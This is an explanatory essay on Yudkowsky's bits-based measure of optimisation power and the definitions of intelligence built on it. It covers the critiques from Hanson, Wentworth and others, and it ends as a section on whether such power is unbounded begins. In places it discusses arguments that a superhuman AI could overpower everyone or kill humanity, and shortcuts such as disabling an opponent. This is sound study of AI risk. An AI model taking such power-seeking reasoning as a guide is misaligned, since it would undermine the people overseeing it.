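# Intelligence as optimisation power, and whether that power is unbounded

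## How optimisation power is defined and measured

Optimisation power is a proposed measure of how strongly an agent, or any other goal-seeking process, steers events towards outcomes that it ranks highly. The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in a series of blog posts in 2008, as the basis for a definition of intelligence that would cover people, animals and machines. It is measured in bits, which are also the unit of information. The less likely the results would have been without the process, the more bits of optimisation power it has.

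Some writers argue from this definition that if intelligence is a quantity of steering ability, and that quantity can grow without limit, then a mind with enough of it might get its way against everyone else combined. Critics reply that scarce resources, organised opposition, chance or the difficulty of computation would stop such a mind well short of that. Much of the dispute depends on what a large number of bits means in practice, and therefore on how one counts them.

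### Knowing the destination but not the route

Yudkowsky starts from the observation that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines visiting a distant city, where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he can predict that the car will reach the airport. He could have made this prediction before getting in, without knowing where in the city the trip would start. Prediction usually requires knowing the starting state and working forward step by step, as when an astronomer uses a model to predict the planets' movements from their present positions. The visitor knows only that his friend wants to reach the airport and knows the city well enough to get there.

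Some readers thought this less remarkable than it sounds. One wrote that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Others answered that the pinball's behaviour can be explained without goals. At almost every point the ball tends to roll downhill, and that local rule is enough to predict where it stops. If the hole is blocked, the ball stops somewhere else. Another reader's example, the thermostat, is harder to dismiss. A thermostat set to 20°C holds the room near 20°C through weather that nobody can forecast, and its switching on and off is as unpredictable as the friend's turns. Yudkowsky's preferred term, "optimisation process", is broad enough to include natural selection, and it is hard to see why it should exclude a thermostat. If optimisation is measured by degree, a thermostat can count as a very weak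 case.

### The formula

Measuring optimisation power in the airport example requires three things. The *outcome space* is the set of possible outcomes, as the analyst has chosen to describe them. In this example, it is the set of places where the car might be when check-in closes. The *preference ordering* ranks those outcomes from worse to better for the agent but doesn't measure how much better. The *baseline distribution* gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or acted at random. For the drive, an obvious baseline is a car that turns at random at every junction.

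Suppose the trip has ten junctions with three choices at each, giving 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes. If 58 of them reach the airport in time, a driver choosing at random succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Halving a probability of 1 ten times gives roughly the same chance (1 in 1,024), so the friend's arrival represents about 10 bits of optimisation power.

The general recipe appears in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. Where the outcomes are not equally likely, a probability replaces the count:

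OP(x) = −log₂ P(x′ ⪰ x)

Here x is the outcome achieved, x′ is any outcome in the space, ⪰ means "at least as good as" in the agent's preference ordering, and P is the probability under the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a blog post comparing several candidate formulas, gives this form for the case with a known baseline. The scores for eight equally likely outcomes with no ties are as follows.

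| Outcome achieved | Baseline chance of doing at least as well | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second best | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| Third best | 3/8 | 1.42 bits |
| Fourth best | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 bits |

Each additional bit halves the baseline's chance of doing as well. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) gives the example of a one-in-a-million target, which is worth about 20 bits. The logarithm keeps the figures manageable, since randomly shuffling letters would take far more than a trillion attempts to match a play by Shakespeare. It also allows the scores of independent results to be added. Two one-in-a-thousand results, worth about 10 bits each, together form a one-in-a-million result worth about 20 bits.

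An action seldom guarantees a particular outcome, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action that gives the best or the worst of the eight outcomes with equal chance has an expected score of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0, or 1.5 bits, which is less than the 2 bits for an action that always gives the second best. An agent that cared intensely about the best outcome and hardly at all about the others might sensibly take the gamble, but a ranking doesn't show how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another.

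This average is also above zero without any steering. Someone who picks blindly among the eight outcomes, as the baseline does, scores about 1.09 bits on average, because lucky draws add bits and unlucky ones never subtract any. The gamble's 1.5 bits are therefore only slightly better than no steering. A single result can also be due to luck. A gambler who wins on one number at a fair roulette wheel with 37 pockets has achieved a 5.2-bit outcome without influencing the wheel, so only a run of results can distinguish power from luck. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* put roulette at one end of a range of activities, chess and Go at the other, and blackjack in the middle, as slightly open to skill.

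Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the score exactly outside small, formal problems, but it can still convey a sense of scale. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and only a minute fraction of the ways of arranging them would produce a vehicle of any kind. The Corolla is heavily optimised in this sense, even though better cars are possible.

Optimisation is possible under the second law of thermodynamics because agents care about some features of the world and are indifferent to most of the rest. The total disorder of an isolated system cannot fall, but an agent can reduce disorder in the features it cares about by moving it elsewhere. Yudkowsky's example is a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of disorder from the switch and moves it somewhere nobody cares about, such as a photon of waste heat.

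### Bits and difficulty

Toby, a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), complained that the posts contained no precise examples, and supplied two tasks as examples. Both require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, and in the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song.

Only two of the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, all zeros and all ones, obey the neighbour rule. A program that prints either of them scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings make pleasant songs, so the song scores lower; if there were two million such strings, the difference would be about 20 bits. Yet a few lines of code can solve the neighbour task instantly, whereas composing a good song takes what most people would call intelligence. Toby's further variant is a bigger problem for the measure. It is a hard route-planning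 problem whose answer is a string of the same length, with exactly two correct versions. Solving it scores the same as printing a row of zeros.

Yudkowsky replied that the neighbour task looks easy only to a mind that has already seen the short program. People invent that program without noticeable effort, so they leave the effort out when judging the task's difficulty. A searcher that couldn't see the pattern, and had only a black box that accepts or rejects whole strings, would find the neighbour task harder than the song because fewer strings satisfy the box. One can also imagine a mind that sings MP3s as easily as people write zeros.

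Another commenter accepted the point about the black box but proposed a box that grades each attempt on a scale from bad to good, so that the searcher can adjust after each one. The row of zeros would then again be much easier to find than the song. This seems right, and it shows that the measure in bits omits how the grades change between a random starting point and the target. Yudkowsky omitted this deliberately. When a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* contrasted climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks, Yudkowsky replied that one kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds at once, and that he was not trying to describe the search space as any particular searcher encounters it.

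For the same reason, he separates optimisation power from what impresses people. When people can see that one obvious program solves a thousand problems, they give credit only once, for writing the program. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, designed it once, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game, and a count of its optimisation power in bits grows with each win.

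Toby's example is compatible with treating the measure as a count of how selective a result is, but it is strong evidence against treating it as a scale of difficulty or brainpower. The row of zeros shows that an enormous quantity of optimisation power can be produced with little effort. Reading the number as difficulty or brainpower is most tempting when someone describes a hypothetical mind as having an enormous quantity of it.

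### What would have happened anyway

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that the measure is behaviourist, because it depends on which state of the world came about and ignores how the agent got there. The commenter imagined two buttons, one that produces the world the agent most prefers and another that produces a taco. Pressing either button takes the same effort, but the scores differ vastly.

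The size of the gap depends on the baseline, though. If the baseline spreads its probability over every possible state of the world, the perfect world is extremely improbable. If the baseline is instead a person who presses one of the same two buttons at random, the perfect world has a probability of one half, so reaching it counts as 1 bit of optimisation and getting the taco counts as 0. With this second baseline, nearly all of the optimisation lies in making the buttons, which seems more sensible.

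The same commenter noted that tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A baseline suited to the surroundings can reflect this by giving the desert taco a lower probability and hence more bits. But choosing that baseline requires already understanding what makes some results harder to obtain than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal. The commenter concluded that finding the right baseline is more or less the whole problem.

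Sometimes the baseline is fairly clear. In the discussion of the same post, one contributor considered a robot that tidies a room. If the room would have had a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. If that chance were 1/4, perhaps because a flatmate sometimes cleans, it would score 2 bits.

Garrett Baker, another participant, found it strange that the score should depend on anybody's expectations. An observer who understood the robot perfectly would not be surprised by the tidy room, so it seemed to Baker that nothing would then count as an optimiser. The reply was that the relevant probability concerns the room *without* the robot. Learning more about the robot does not change that probability, and learning that the room would certainly have stayed messy raises the score. One can even define the measurement without expectations, as a controlled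 experiment that compares two identically messy rooms, one with the robot and one without.

That reply works well for robots and rooms, but less well where no one can run the comparison or where "without the agent" has several meanings. If the friend is simply removed, the car never reaches the airport, and the formula gives no finite score for a probability of zero. If the comparison is with a driver who turns at random, the friend's arrival scores 10 bits. If it is with an ordinary stranger who can read road signs, the arrival may score almost nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that people make this last comparison all the time without noticing. They take human common sense as the starting point, so they give a machine no credit for a solution that is obvious to a person, however unlikely a random process would be to produce it.

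The measure also depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. If outcomes are just counted, the robot gets 1 bit when the room can only be tidy or untidy, but 11 bits when the analyst lists 2,047 kinds of mess alongside the one tidy state. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example, a list that begins with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and goes on to include a huge number of ways of breaking them. An agent that prefers the first item would get a very high score by doing nothing.

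Using probabilities instead of counts prevents this trick, because impossible outcomes have zero probability and splitting one kind of mess into several does not change the total probability of mess. But the score can still depend on how outcomes are described. Suppose the tidy state, which has a probability of 1/2048, divides into four equally likely arrangements of the furniture, and the agent ranks one of them above the other three. Reaching that arrangement is now worth 13 bits instead of 11. An agent with fussier preferences has smaller targets, so it can score higher for what may be nearly the same work.

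### The trouble with adding utilities

A preference ordering ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If three outcomes are equally likely, achieving the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a defect and looks for a formula that uses a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for its value.

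Utility functions come from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. But the theorem doesn't fix the function's zero point or unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling every utility, or adding a hundred to each, gives a function that describes the same agent. If a formula's result changes under such a rescaling, it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Alex Altair's attempt to define optimisation power through the rate at which utility rises ran into this problem.

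One way around this problem is to measure every utility from that of the worst outcome. The score is then −log₂ of the share of the baseline's expected utility, above that floor, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change this share. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 10, the best accounts for 10 of the 11 units above the floor, so reaching it scores −log₂(10/11), or about 0.14 bits. The second best scores zero because it and the best together account for all 11 units. It would still score zero if its utility were 9, so the proposal fails on the kind of case that prompted it.

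*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also rejects the formula because it is sensitive to the worst outcome. A measure of what an agent achieved should not depend on a disaster that could never occur, but this one does. If an imaginary catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero is added to the list, the three real outcomes are 1,000, 1,001 and 1,010 units above the worst outcome, and the score for reaching the best rises from 0.14 bits to 1.58. The post says the effect can drive the score down as far as one likes, but with the formula as it stands, the score rises towards the figure that the plain ordering gives.

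John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, took a different route, through the theory of codes. A code represents each state of the world by a string of bits, and an efficient code keeps the strings short for probable states, as Morse code uses one dot for E and four symbols for Q. Wentworth chooses the code to suit the world that the agent wants. On a model that makes a house probable, a finished house has a short description and a pile of timber has a long one, so a builder who turns the timber into a house shortens the description of the site. To build such a model from a utility function u, set

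q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

where α is any positive number and Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one. The code for outcome x then has length log₂ Z − αu(x). Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, making the expected description as short as possible is exactly the same task as making expected utility as large as possible.

The expected description length splits into two parts, one for how unpredictable the world is and one for how far its probabilities lie from those of the target model. Any maximiser of expected utility is therefore in effect pushing the world to resemble a particular model. However, the result does not give an absolute count of bits. An outcome worth three extra units of utility has a description three bits shorter if α is 1, and thirty bits shorter if α is 10. The agent makes the same choices in both cases, so we cannot determine the right α from its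 behaviour. Wentworth notes that α can be chosen freely, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the extra bits are just relabelled units of utility.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader called localdeity also gave examples in which bits of optimisation don't track effort. In one, there are ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable, there are about 17 trillion possible arrangements, so either outcome is worth 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Typing a chosen string of 100 digits picks out one possibility in 10¹⁰⁰, or 332 bits, while being the richest of eight billion people is worth about 33 bits.

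Wentworth answered that lifting matters because the energy could have gone into something else the agent wants. If the outcome space includes those other things, the score takes into account the energy needed to reach the top row. This reply is fair in principle, but it makes the number of bits depend on a description of everything the agent might have done with its energy. Yudkowsky accounts for resources separately, by defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

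Later proposals have moved away from a single number based on a ranking. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) observes that a ranking alone does not determine how to combine an agent's results over time, so the analyst must make another arbitrary choice, such as judging a whole history by its median state. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a formal measure of how goal-directed a system is, which is related to optimisation power but distinct from it. The measure applies to causal models and to the step-by-step decision problems common in machine learning, and it works with either a known utility function or a class of candidates.

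### What the measure is good for

One reason to keep this measure despite its dependencies is that it allows comparisons between agents with different aims. Average utility does not, because agents' utilities have no common unit. IQ tests do not either, and Yudkowsky likens them to judging the Wright brothers' aircraft by a scale standardised on pigeons. Improbability under an agreed baseline can at least be compared across a chess program, a bacterium and a company, provided that the analyst describes the outcomes for each in comparable detail.

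The score also helps people recognise optimisation when nobody has stated a goal. It measures how surprising a result would be without an optimiser, so a very surprising result is a reason to suspect one. Explorers who found alien cables made of a high-temperature superconductor could infer design without knowing what the electricity was for.

An improbable outcome is not enough to show that a mind was aiming for it. Any particular string of thirty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, and one could always claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly the string that came up. The economist Robin Hanson remarked in the comments on *Optimization* that, without some limit on the preferences one is willing to consider, any behaviour at all would count as optimisation. Yudkowsky guards against this by comparing description lengths. Stating what a mind wants and how capable it is makes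 a description of the world longer, so the statement is justified only if it shortens the description of later events by more than that. Saying that a friend wants to reach the airport meets this test on every trip, while saying that the lottery wanted the six numbers it drew does not.

Even when measured against the right goal, a score does not show how strong the evidence for an optimiser is. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* supposed that any optimiser in the area would be known to achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence that no optimiser was present, even though chance would match or beat it only once in 1,024 tries. Weighing the two hypotheses requires the probability of the actual result under each, and the formula gives only part of the information needed for the chance hypothesis.

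Yudkowsky treats the measure mainly as an ideal, like perfect probabilistic reasoning or exact maximisation of expected utility. Nobody can carry these out in practice, but they make clear what practical methods are trying to approximate. Optimisation power is also useful because it sets aside the question of whether a system "really" thinks. A machine that can reliably bring about improbable and harmful results is no less harmful for being merely mechanical.

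The formula has no term for dividing the credit for a result among the things that produced it. A reader named Will observed that he might build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could probably build only a litter or a wooden bicycle, although his abilities are the same in both places. Yudkowsky replied that this was one of his reasons for speaking of optimisation processes instead of optimisers, since a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. The bits in the finished plant belong to all of them together.

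## How intelligence is derived from optimisation power

A score in bits measures how small a target a process hit, but not what resources it used or whether it could hit other kinds of target. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimisation*, which also takes into account the resources a process uses and the range of problems it can handle. Both criteria had precedents. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources to achieve goals, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Yudkowsky's own contribution is to start from a quantity measured in bits.

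### Economy and range

Natural selection shows why resources matter. It has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, so it is a powerful designer if we count only bits. But it needed about 3.85 billion years and, on the figure Yudkowsky uses in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, some 10⁴⁴ experiments. He expects that human engineers with the same time and number of trials would far surpass biology. The difference is partly in how they search. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves gradually from one design to a neighbouring one, whereas an engineer can calculate the slope and its curvature and go most of the way to the nearest optimum in one step. One reader objected that evolution has also improved its own search methods, for instance through sexual reproduction. That reduces the difference, but evolution still needs living organisms to test a change that an engineer can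 often test on paper.

If a measure of intelligence ignored resources, the best problem-solver would usually be exhaustive search, as a commenter on *Optimization* pointed out. A program that tries every possibility eventually finds the best one, and so earns the maximum number of bits. Yudkowsky had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest rating AI systems by their memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He thought this treated the resources a system uses as results it achieves, a complaint that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made about people who count lines of code as output.

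Yudkowsky suggested a second way of accounting for the resources a system uses, which is to count the optimisation that went into it beforehand. This deals with systems that need little computation because somebody has already done the work. He gave an example in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, replying to the reader who had contrasted climbing one hill with finding the highest of many peaks. A program now plays provably perfect draughts, and he thought that if easy searches earned less credit, playing draughts would count as taking no optimisation power at all. The program needs little search during a game because its makers' computers had already searched for years. It looks much less brilliant if one counts that earlier search as well as the operations in a single game.

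Another reader objected that "intelligent" in ordinary English describes what a mind can do, not the resources it uses. If a supercomputer reasons like an eight-year-old, and a phone with a thousandth of the resources reasons like a seven-year-old, most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but a simple ratio of ability to resources would rank the phone far higher.

The second condition, range, separates people from other animals and from Deep Blue. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could steer only what happened on a chessboard. Yudkowsky also doesn't want a domain to be limited by the rules of a task. Outside a tournament, a chess player could take the opponent's queen off the board by hand, or shoot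 the opponent, and Yudkowsky counts such shortcuts as creative. Similarly, people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes pursue the candle-maker's goal using parts of the world that candle-makers knew nothing about.

Toby, the commenter who had compared strings of zeros with songs, observed that the range of domains could not include all of them. The "no free lunch" theorems in computer science show that, averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, no search method does better than any other, including blind guessing. A method that exploits a pattern fails where the pattern is reversed. Range therefore has to mean range over some favoured set of problems, such as those that tend to arise in the real world, and Yudkowsky doesn't list or weight them. He instead offers a rough check that a good definition should give high marks to something that could build a Dyson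 sphere (a shell of energy collectors around a star) and low marks to something that would fail to make a simple cart even if it had hands and every wish to succeed.

### Wealth and power

Before Yudkowsky published the full definition, Robin Hanson asked in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* how optimisation power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a raw number of bits in an arbitrary domain, and that his next post would address the question. Another reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys an iPhone uses the abilities of the engineers who designed it.

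Answering Hanson's question requires counting the resources used. The range of domains in which an agent succeeds can't settle it, because money is useful in almost every domain. If a billionaire and a penniless traveller both reach the same remote island, they have achieved the same improbable result, but the traveller gets more credit for intelligence because he used fewer resources.

*"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a blog post on this problem, adds physical strength, connections, attractiveness and charisma to the things that help people achieve goals but that we don't usually call intelligence. These are harder to measure than money, which comes in units. It is hard to say, for example, how much of a friendship with a minister someone used up in getting a permit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises a similar difficulty about political authority in *The mistake of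 conflating intelligence and power* (2026). In his view, Donald Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and has little to do with how well Trump's brain would optimise in isolation.

Yudkowsky's definition can accommodate this if authority is a resource. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed counting something as a resource if it could serve several goals and, once spent on one, is no longer available for the others. Money and computing time easily qualify, but authority qualifies only in part, since a president who gives an order today can usually give another tomorrow, and may even gain authority if the first one works out well.

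### Hanson's production function

Hanson's other objection was that dividing by "the resources used" makes little sense even when we know what they are. He proposed that Yudkowsky borrow the *production function* from economics, a formula for how output depends on several inputs at once:

Q = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here Q is a system's output on a particular task, and the x's are its inputs and features, such as memory, computing time and training. The partial derivative ∂Q/∂x₁ is the rate at which output rises with the first input while the others stay fixed. Hanson admitted that it would be difficult to group many different tasks and inputs under a few headings, and then to decide which inputs or features to call the system's intelligence. He thought it was hard even to study how people's output varies with IQ, which researchers had long done.

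Yudkowsky answered that a partial derivative also divides output by resources, only at the margin, and asked whether it was much less naive than the simple ratio. His own example suggests that the derivative is less naive. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, in the same domain and with the same utility function. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, yet Yudkowsky thought that one of them, probably the second, might be much better designed.

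A comparison with blind guessing supports him. Suppose for simplicity that each operation tests one random candidate. A 40-bit target is one candidate in about 1.1 trillion, so a trillion guesses would hit it about 60% of the time. Doubling the number of guesses adds only one bit to the target they can be expected to reach. An 80-bit target is one candidate in 1.2 × 10²⁴, so two trillion guesses would have about a 1 in 600 billion chance of hitting it. Blind guessing could therefore easily match the first mind but would almost never match the second. The ratio of bits to operations doesn't reflect this difference, because bits are logarithmic and operations are not.

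Even so, we have seen each mind at only one budget. A commenter pointed out that nobody knows what either would do with the other's resources, and proposed the ability to scale up and down as a further dimension of intelligence. A human mind with ten times the memory might work better, or the extra information might overwhelm it. Suppose, for example, that the first mind gains one bit from a doubled budget, while the second can't run at all on less than two trillion operations.

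| Operations available | First mind | Second mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 40 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 trillion | 41 bits | 80 bits |

The first mind does better on the small budget and the second does better on the large one. A production function can represent both rows, unlike a single ratio.

Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He called the division "handwaving", a reminder to consider resources rather than a formula for a useful number. He could defend an ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. He added that he might have to settle for a *partial* ordering, in which some pairs of minds have a definite ranking and others have none. The two minds in the table are an unranked pair. Others would include a fast mind that needs a great deal of memory and a slow one that needs little, or a better chemist and a better negotiator. A partial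 ordering still allows the claim that one mind is more intelligent than another, if the first does better in every domain at every level of resources, but not the claim that a mind is a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

Yudkowsky had his own objections to Hanson's proposal. Economists work most easily with fungible goods, whose units are interchangeable, but most products of thought are not fungible. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce an essay, neither the memories nor the sentences are interchangeable, so it is unclear how much went in or came out. Market prices put everything into a common unit, but they depend on who does the valuing, and a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with bad valuations. An AI, like a hedge fund, has to value resources and results itself. Prices are even less help in judging the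 intelligence of a whole economy, because a more capable system might value the same resources quite differently.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested a way to value resources within a single mind. A mind that allocates its resources well gains nothing by moving a little computing power from one task to another, so the last unit must be worth the same in every task. But an outside observer can't assume that the mind allocates well. If it would rather have one unit of memory than two units of processing, memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be half as good at using its processor.

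Hanson was right that output depends on several inputs and is seldom proportional to any of them. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, an observer can't learn what an unfamiliar mind wants, or how to value what it uses, by writing down a production function. The available data don't fill this gap either. Studies of what employers pay for IQ cover only differences among people, so they can't be used to answer Yudkowsky's question of how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

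Some readers thought resources needed no separate term. A contributor to *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) argued that the measure in bits already includes the costs of computing. This is plausible when those costs affect something the agent wants, such as when a program calculates for so long that it misses an opportunity. But the measure leaves out costs the agent is indifferent to, so two programs that achieve the same result get the same score even if one of them uses a city's electricity to do it.

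### How later writers used the definition

The definition spread despite this concession. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted it in 2012, defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used. They wanted to discuss machines more capable than people without relying on human-centred ideas of intelligence. In *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Muehlhauser kept the formula and described it as imprecise but useful. He pointed to self-driving cars as another field in which people worked with loose, functional definitions.

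By 2013, Yudkowsky had become more cautious about this definition. He wrote that he had invented it for other purposes and that it might not suit the study of self-improving machines, because almost nothing in the historical record corresponds to the narrowness of a target. He compared the problem to early scientists asking why fire is hot. If they defined fire as the release of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, they would be building a theory into the question. It would be safer to point at the bright, hot stuff coming off the sticks. For intelligence, he suggested pointing at whatever comes out of brains and can play chess, price bonds and invent guns. This approach also helps answer the charge that a powerful mind dominates merely by definition, since a choice of words cannot settle what a machine will be able to do.

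### Prediction and steering

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their online supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* still defines intelligence by what it does, just as one might define "engine" to include both a rocket and a hamster in a wheel. They now divide that work into *prediction*, which is anticipating what will happen, and *steering*, which is bringing about a chosen outcome. They argue that only prediction has a more or less objective standard of success.

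The argument concerns how to reward a forecaster. If a training program rewards an AI in proportion to the number it assigns to whatever turns out to be true, the AI will learn to assign enormous numbers to everything. Requiring the numbers to add up to 100% prevents this but still rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that the sky is blue with probability 80% and grey with probability 20%. Announcing those probabilities earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68 on average, while announcing 100% for blue earns 0.8. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64 instead of 0.68 because they omit the second term.

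Rewarding the *logarithm* of the probability assigned to the truth removes the incentive to exaggerate. If p is the forecaster's real probability for blue and q the announced one, the average score is

p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

This is highest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which happens when q = p. For the forecaster who believes the probability is 80%, the two rules compare as follows.

| Announced chance of blue | Average reward, proportional rule | Average reward, logarithmic rule |
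|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.76 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| 100% | 0.80 | −∞ |

Yudkowsky and Soares also want a scoring rule to give the same total whether several predictions are treated as one question or as many. Other rules reward honesty too, but only the logarithm has this second property. Suppose a forecaster gives a blue sky a probability of 80%, and dry ground under a blue sky 50%. The probability of both is then 40%. If both turn out true, the separate scores are −0.32 and −1, which add up to −1.32, the score for the combined prediction. Developers train AI systems to predict using this rule.

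Two minds with the same information should make increasingly similar predictions as they improve, because all forecasts are tested against the same reality. This seems right for any fixed list of questions. However, it does not determine how much weight to give to forecasting the weather against forecasting elections, so a comparison between two specialists still depends on the choice of domains.

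Steering also involves a free choice of destination. Two opposing generals may be equally skilled and want opposite results. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a failure for her and a success for him. Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. They take it to show, roughly, that anything pursuing some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. "Inefficient" here means giving something up for nothing or turning down a free gain, not using many resources per bit. We can check the beliefs for accuracy, but the theorem does not restrict which outcomes the utility function ranks highly.

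Their illustration is Aesop's fox, which leaps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they were sour. Suppose a rabbit that can jump higher then offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing, and the fox refuses. If the fox wanted the grapes, it has missed a bargain, and if it didn't, it wasted energy leaping. The fox has let what it could get affect what it believed.

The theorem supports a somewhat weaker claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their gambles as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived beliefs and utilities together from an agent's choices. Both results describe how a consistent agent behaves, not what is inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that real AI systems need not have separate modules for prediction and steering, and add that good prediction itself requires steering. A physicist who wants better forecasts has to design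 experiments, and to change plans if the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next is a form of steering. Still, they expect the difference to matter in training, because more data and computing power tend to correct an AI's false predictions but do not correct its goals in the same way.

### A market, a chess program and an adviser

Yudkowsky and Soares use the stock market as an example of prediction without anything resembling a brain. Today's price for a large company is a good guide to tomorrow's, because traders who spot an error can profit by correcting it. Individuals sometimes beat the market. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years from an investment in Bank of America, but that was a judgement about one company among thousands. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Intelligence in Economics*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's posts, measured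 such success in bits, counting each doubling of capital relative to the market as one bit of extra information. An investor who outperforms by 25% a year gains log₂ 1.25, or about a third of a bit, each year. Over fifty years, that adds up to about 16 bits, the amount of information in two typed characters.

The market therefore predicts very well within its field. It is harder to rate as an efficient cross-domain optimiser, because it has no obvious preference ordering of its own and a fair count of its resources would include the labour of its traders and analysts.

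Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, steers the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries, provided, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, that nobody turns it off. Reaching for the power switch is the kind of shortcut that Yudkowsky calls creative, and it lies outside Stockfish's range, so the program cannot respond. By the 2008 definition, Stockfish is extremely capable in one domain but has almost no general intelligence. In the terms of 2025, it steers within a narrow domain.

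A reader of the 2008 posts proposed a more awkward case, a machine that works out what its user wants and recommends a nearly ideal course of action. The reader thought this machine was clearly intelligent, even though it has no target of its own. The definition can still apply if the user supplies the preference ordering. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows one to score a plan by how few of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. In the earlier airport example, an adviser who names a route that gets there in time has produced a 10-bit plan, no matter who wanted to catch the flight.

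The same reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent if nobody were there to move its pieces. Yudkowsky asked in return how one would tell the difference between a heavy metal box and a Deep Blue with no means of acting. Another reader remarked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player, if only it could communicate. Without any output, there is nothing to measure. Once there is some output, the quality of the advice can be measured separately from the power to carry it out. If the traveller ignores the adviser and misses the flight, the recommended route still scores 10 bits.

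## What it means to call optimisation power unbounded

None of these definitions limits how much optimisation power a mind could have. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, observe that people often assume without argument that the power of a superintelligence would be "practically unbounded". They define a superintelligence as a mind with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as one likes, subject only to the laws of physics. They conclude that even unbounded cognitive ability would not bring unbounded skill in dealing with the world.

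"Unbounded" can mean at least four things here, and an argument for one of them is seldom an argument for the others:

- Optimisation power has no maximum, so whatever score one mind gets, another could get a higher one.
- There may be a maximum, but it is far above what people can do.
- Each further gain in ability keeps paying for itself, because the extra results are worth more than the gain cost.
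- No opponent or obstacle can stop a mind that has enough ability.

### The highest possible score

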